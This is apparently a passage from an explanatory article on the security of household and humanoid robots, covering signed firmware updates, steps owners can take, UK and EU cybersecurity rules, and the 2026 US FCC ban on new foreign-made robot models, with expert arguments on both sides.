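The first two measures depend on each other. In Laflamme's test, knowing one G1's key was not enough to control another, but Unitree's cloud gave out the keys without checking who owned the robots. An ownership check is likewise of little use if every robot accepts the same password and an intruder can connect to one directly.

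Signed updates use a pair of keys. The maker calculates a short fingerprint H(u) of an update u and signs it with a private key that never leaves the company:

s = Sign(private key, H(u))

The robot uses its public key to check that the signature matches the update's fingerprint, and installs the update only if it does. The public key can't be used to create signatures, so an attacker who takes a robot apart and extracts the key still can't forge an update. The robot also has to reject genuine but outdated versions, or an intruder could reinstall one with a known flaw.

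Local control is the most thorough protection against remote attackers, but it is hard to combine with a large language model that runs on a server. As a compromise, the robot and the owner's phone could exchange a secret at home during setup, so that the server could pass on the phone's commands but not forge them. The model's plans would still come from the server, so the robot would need to limit what those plans can do.

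The maker of a robot such as Neo could require the owner to accept each teleoperation session, and could end sessions automatically after a set time. Operators could log in with a physical security key, which is harder to steal remotely than a password. The maker should store session records away from the robot, where someone who hijacks it cannot reach them.

A server fix protects every robot at once, but a firmware update protects only the robots that install it. If a quarter of the owners who hadn't yet updated did so each month, about 32% of robots (0.75⁴) would still be vulnerable after four months. Automatic updates shorten this delay, but only if the maker writes a fix. The December 2026 database listed confirmed fixes for only about half of the flaws specific to robots.

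### What owners can do

Changing the app password and removing old users is the most useful step after a partner, lodger or carer moves out. A unique password, with a second login step if the app offers one, helps against strangers with stolen passwords. None of these measures would have stopped the DJI or Shark attacks, which didn't need the victim's password.

Updates matter most when a flaw is in the robot itself. Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has warned about two Eufy vacuums, the Omni C20 and X10 Pro Omni. Their owners should install firmware 1.6.4 or later.

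A separate guest Wi-Fi network makes it harder for a hijacked robot to reach the family's computers, but it doesn't protect the robot, because commands from the maker's cloud still get through. Disconnecting the robot from the internet blocks those commands. Many vacuums can still clean at the press of a button without a connection, though the owner may lose maps and schedules. A robot that relies on a model in the cloud may lose most of its functions.

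The surest protection is physical, such as shutting a robot vacuum out of the bedroom or switching a humanoid off. Before paying, buyers can also check how long the maker promises updates and whether it has an address for reporting security flaws.

### The rules in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to connected consumer products since 29 April 2024. Under its regulations, each product must have its own password or let the user set one. The maker must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and tell buyers how long the product will receive security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

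These demands are modest. A maker can comply by announcing a very short support period. The password rule would forbid Yarbo's shared password, but it doesn't cover cryptographic keys, such as the one UniPwn exploited. The regulations also don't require a server to check who owns a robot.

EU rules for radio equipment have required internet-connected wireless products to protect personal data and networks since 1 August 2025. The Cyber Resilience Act goes further, but most of it doesn't apply until 11 December 2027. From then on, makers must not sell products with known exploitable flaws, and they must protect products against unauthorised access and provide free security updates. Support must last at least five years, unless people would normally use the product for less time. The Act also covers servers that a product needs in order to work, so a missing ownership check on such a server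 would count as a defect in the robot.

The Act's reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours and submit a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It must also inform affected users. These rules cover robots already on the market.

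The reporting duty applies only if a malicious person has used the flaw. The intruders who shouted abuse through Ecovacs vacuums would probably have met that condition if they had used a flaw rather than stolen passwords. The flaws at DJI and Shark would not have met it, because researchers found and reported them. A maker could therefore still keep quiet about a serious flaw that only a researcher had found, at least until the main duties begin.

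Under the Act, most makers of household robots will be able to assess their own compliance. Connected toys that talk or film will need an outside assessment unless the maker follows recognised European standards. Fines for breaking the main security requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires a machine's control system to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a physical hazard. Makers must also protect safety-critical software against tampering, and the machine must record changes to it. These rules fill a gap in the robot safety standards, which deal mainly with accidents.

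The regulation excludes domestic appliances that already fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, and most robot vacuums are probably among them. Robot mowers are garden machinery and should be covered. A humanoid that folds laundry is harder to classify, although it seems much closer to the kind of machine the regulation was written for.

### The American ban on new foreign models

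Most electronic devices need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026, the FCC added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses a risk to national security. New models of listed equipment can't get approval. The FCC (2026) says in its fact sheet that it can't make such additions on its own and must follow the findings of national security agencies.

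The FCC (2026) quotes the agencies' two reasons in its public notice. The agencies say that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the American economy and national security, and that the robots pose a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure and people's safety. They add that hostile actors could use data from the robots to spy on Americans or "to remotely commandeer the robots".

K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that they cite the exposed DJI vacuums, UniPwn and the Go1 backdoor as evidence. Of the three, only the Go1's preinstalled program looks like something a maker might have planted, and even that may have been a careless support tool. The other two were ordinary mistakes, and SharkNinja, an American company, made one much like DJI's.

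The ban covers far more than the humanoids described in many headlines. It applies to robots that move along the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) including any dock, sense their surroundings and connect to a network. K&L Gates reports that the FCC has confirmed this includes vacuums and lawn mowers. Fixed industrial arms and medical devices are exempt. A keychain-sized Eiliko is too light to be covered, even though its users' conversations were exposed.

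A robot is "foreign-produced" unless it is made in the United States and domestic components make up more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029, according to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), which cites the regulation, but K&L Gates gives 70%. The company's nationality doesn't matter. The California vacuum maker Matic may need a waiver because it buys most of its components abroad, according to Straight Arrow News' *How Roombas got swept up in a ban on importing robots*.

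Robots that people already own are unaffected, and shops can keep selling models that the FCC approved earlier. IDC (2026) points out that makers can also ship newly built units of those models, so only the next hardware version is blocked. An approved vacuum with poor security can therefore stay on sale while its better-protected successor is barred. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, units that a maker puts on the market after the deadline must comply even if the design is old.

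The listing could have made existing robots less safe, because FCC rules from December 2025 bar makers from modifying approved equipment once it is on the list. Sidley notes that this would have blocked even small security patches. On the day of the listing, the FCC waived the rule for software updates that protect consumers, until at least 1 January 2029. It had extended similar waivers for drones and routers in May, according to *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Stacey Higginbotham of Consumer Reports warns that owners could stop receiving patches when the waiver ends.

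Makers of new foreign models can ask the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, for an exemption, but they must apply by 1 January 2028. They must describe their ownership and supply chain and present a plan to manufacture in the United States. The application contains "not one question about encryption, or authentication", according to Justin Stewart, a security specialist quoted in Consumer Reports' *What the FCC Ban on Foreign-Made Robot Vacuums Means for U.S. Consumers*.

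### Where a robot was made, or how well it resists attack

The best argument for judging robots by origin is that tests can miss a threat. In *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), Robert Little, a robotics adviser who supports the ban, says he thinks the administration sees a risk beyond any one company because the Chinese government has authority over firms in China. If a government ordered a maker to spy on its customers, the maker could send their robots a properly signed update. The robots would accept it, and a laboratory that had tested the previous version would have found nothing wrong.

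Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block* that a clean sample proves nothing about the next unit, because someone could alter a single robot's hardware on the production line or during shipping. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argues in the FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026) that the government should act before critical infrastructure depends on these machines.

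These arguments support a narrower rule than the one the United States adopted. Little describes reasoning about China, but the listing also covers robots from Sweden and Japan. In *8 Experts Weigh In On The FCC Foreign Robot Ban* (Koetsier, 2026), Samuel Reeves, head of FORT Robotics, objects to this effect on allies. A robot that passes the American test could also contain Krell's altered chip, because a chip may make up only a small part of the cost. A separate FCC rule from July bars components with processing ability if they come from companies named on the list, but it does not cover every foreign supplier.

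Supporters of testing base their case on the flaws that researchers find. Matt Wyckhouse, founder of the security firm Finite State, told IMPO that security is "a property of engineering, not geography". He accepts that origin matters and supports making more critical technology at home, but wants the government to assess the devices too. He suggests using the requirements of the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary American security label still in preparation, much as the EU uses the Cyber Resilience Act.

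Others are harsher. Seemant Sehgal of the security firm BreachLock says that blocking imports without a plan for devices already in use is "a procurement policy dressed up as a security measure". John Strand of Black Hills Information Security considers the ban closer to protectionism, an accusation Beijing has also made, according to PBS's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). The Internet Governance Project's *Fake Cybersecurity* (2026) had already argued that the earlier ban on foreign routers did nothing for security.

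Many people on both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome. Wyckhouse, Sehgal and Strand run security firms. The ban's supporters include Boston Dynamics and Standard Bots, American robot makers that stand to gain from less competition. Gavin Kenneally, head of Ghost Robotics, defends the ban by calling spyware on Chinese robots in the United States "an active fact". His company's Vision 60 still had no public fix for its emergency-stop flaw in early December.

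The table compares the two approaches by applying the rules to flaws that researchers have already found. Its entries are interpretations of the rules, not rulings by courts or regulators.

| Flaw | British rules | Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | FCC listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarbo's shared password | Forbidden | Forbidden | Blocks new foreign models |
| UniPwn's shared key | Not covered | Forbidden | Blocks new foreign models |
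| No ownership check on DJI's servers | Not covered | Forbidden | Blocks new foreign models, but an American one could have the same flaw |
| Strangers' access to Eiliko's records | Not covered | Forbidden | Not covered, because the robot is too light |
| A harmful update ordered by a government | Not covered | Forbidden, but hard to detect | Blocks new foreign models |

For household robots, the case for requiring tested security is stronger than the case for restricting imports by origin. The known takeovers relied on stolen access or on mistakes that a competent tester could find, and no government is known to have used a household robot against the people living with it. Origin matters more at a military base or a power station, where a foreign state has a stronger motive to take over a robot. A government could also combine the two approaches by asking foreign makers for proof of security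 in the same application where they describe their factories.

### Effects of the ban so far

The first exemptions came on 9 September 2026, for four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna. In October, Intel received one for factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. Krell had predicted that no Chinese robot maker would be approved, because no Chinese maker had been approved under the similar bans on drones and routers.

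Production also shows early signs of moving to the United States. RoboStore, a US distributor of Chinese humanoids, has sped up its plans to manufacture there, according to Ars Technica's *US distributor of China’s most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026). Georg Stieler, a robotics adviser quoted by Demaitre, doubts that restrictions alone will create an industry. He says the United States still has no competitive mass-market maker of consumer drones after years of limits on Chinese ones.

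Stieler also expects the ban to cut American researchers off from future low-cost Chinese robots. This could harm security, because researchers tend to test the robots they can afford. Makers can still import up to 4,000 units of a model for research and development, but K&L Gates reports that the FCC has proposed lowering the limit to 40 for foreign-made robots.

None of these reports measures a change in how easily strangers can hijack household robots. The ban is unlikely to have caused one in four months, because it leaves existing models on sale. The larger effects are still forecasts. Koetsier cites an IDC projection that the number of humanoids sold in the United States could be 41% lower by 2027 and 58% lower by 2030. That would leave fewer humanoids to hijack but would not make the remaining ones more secure.
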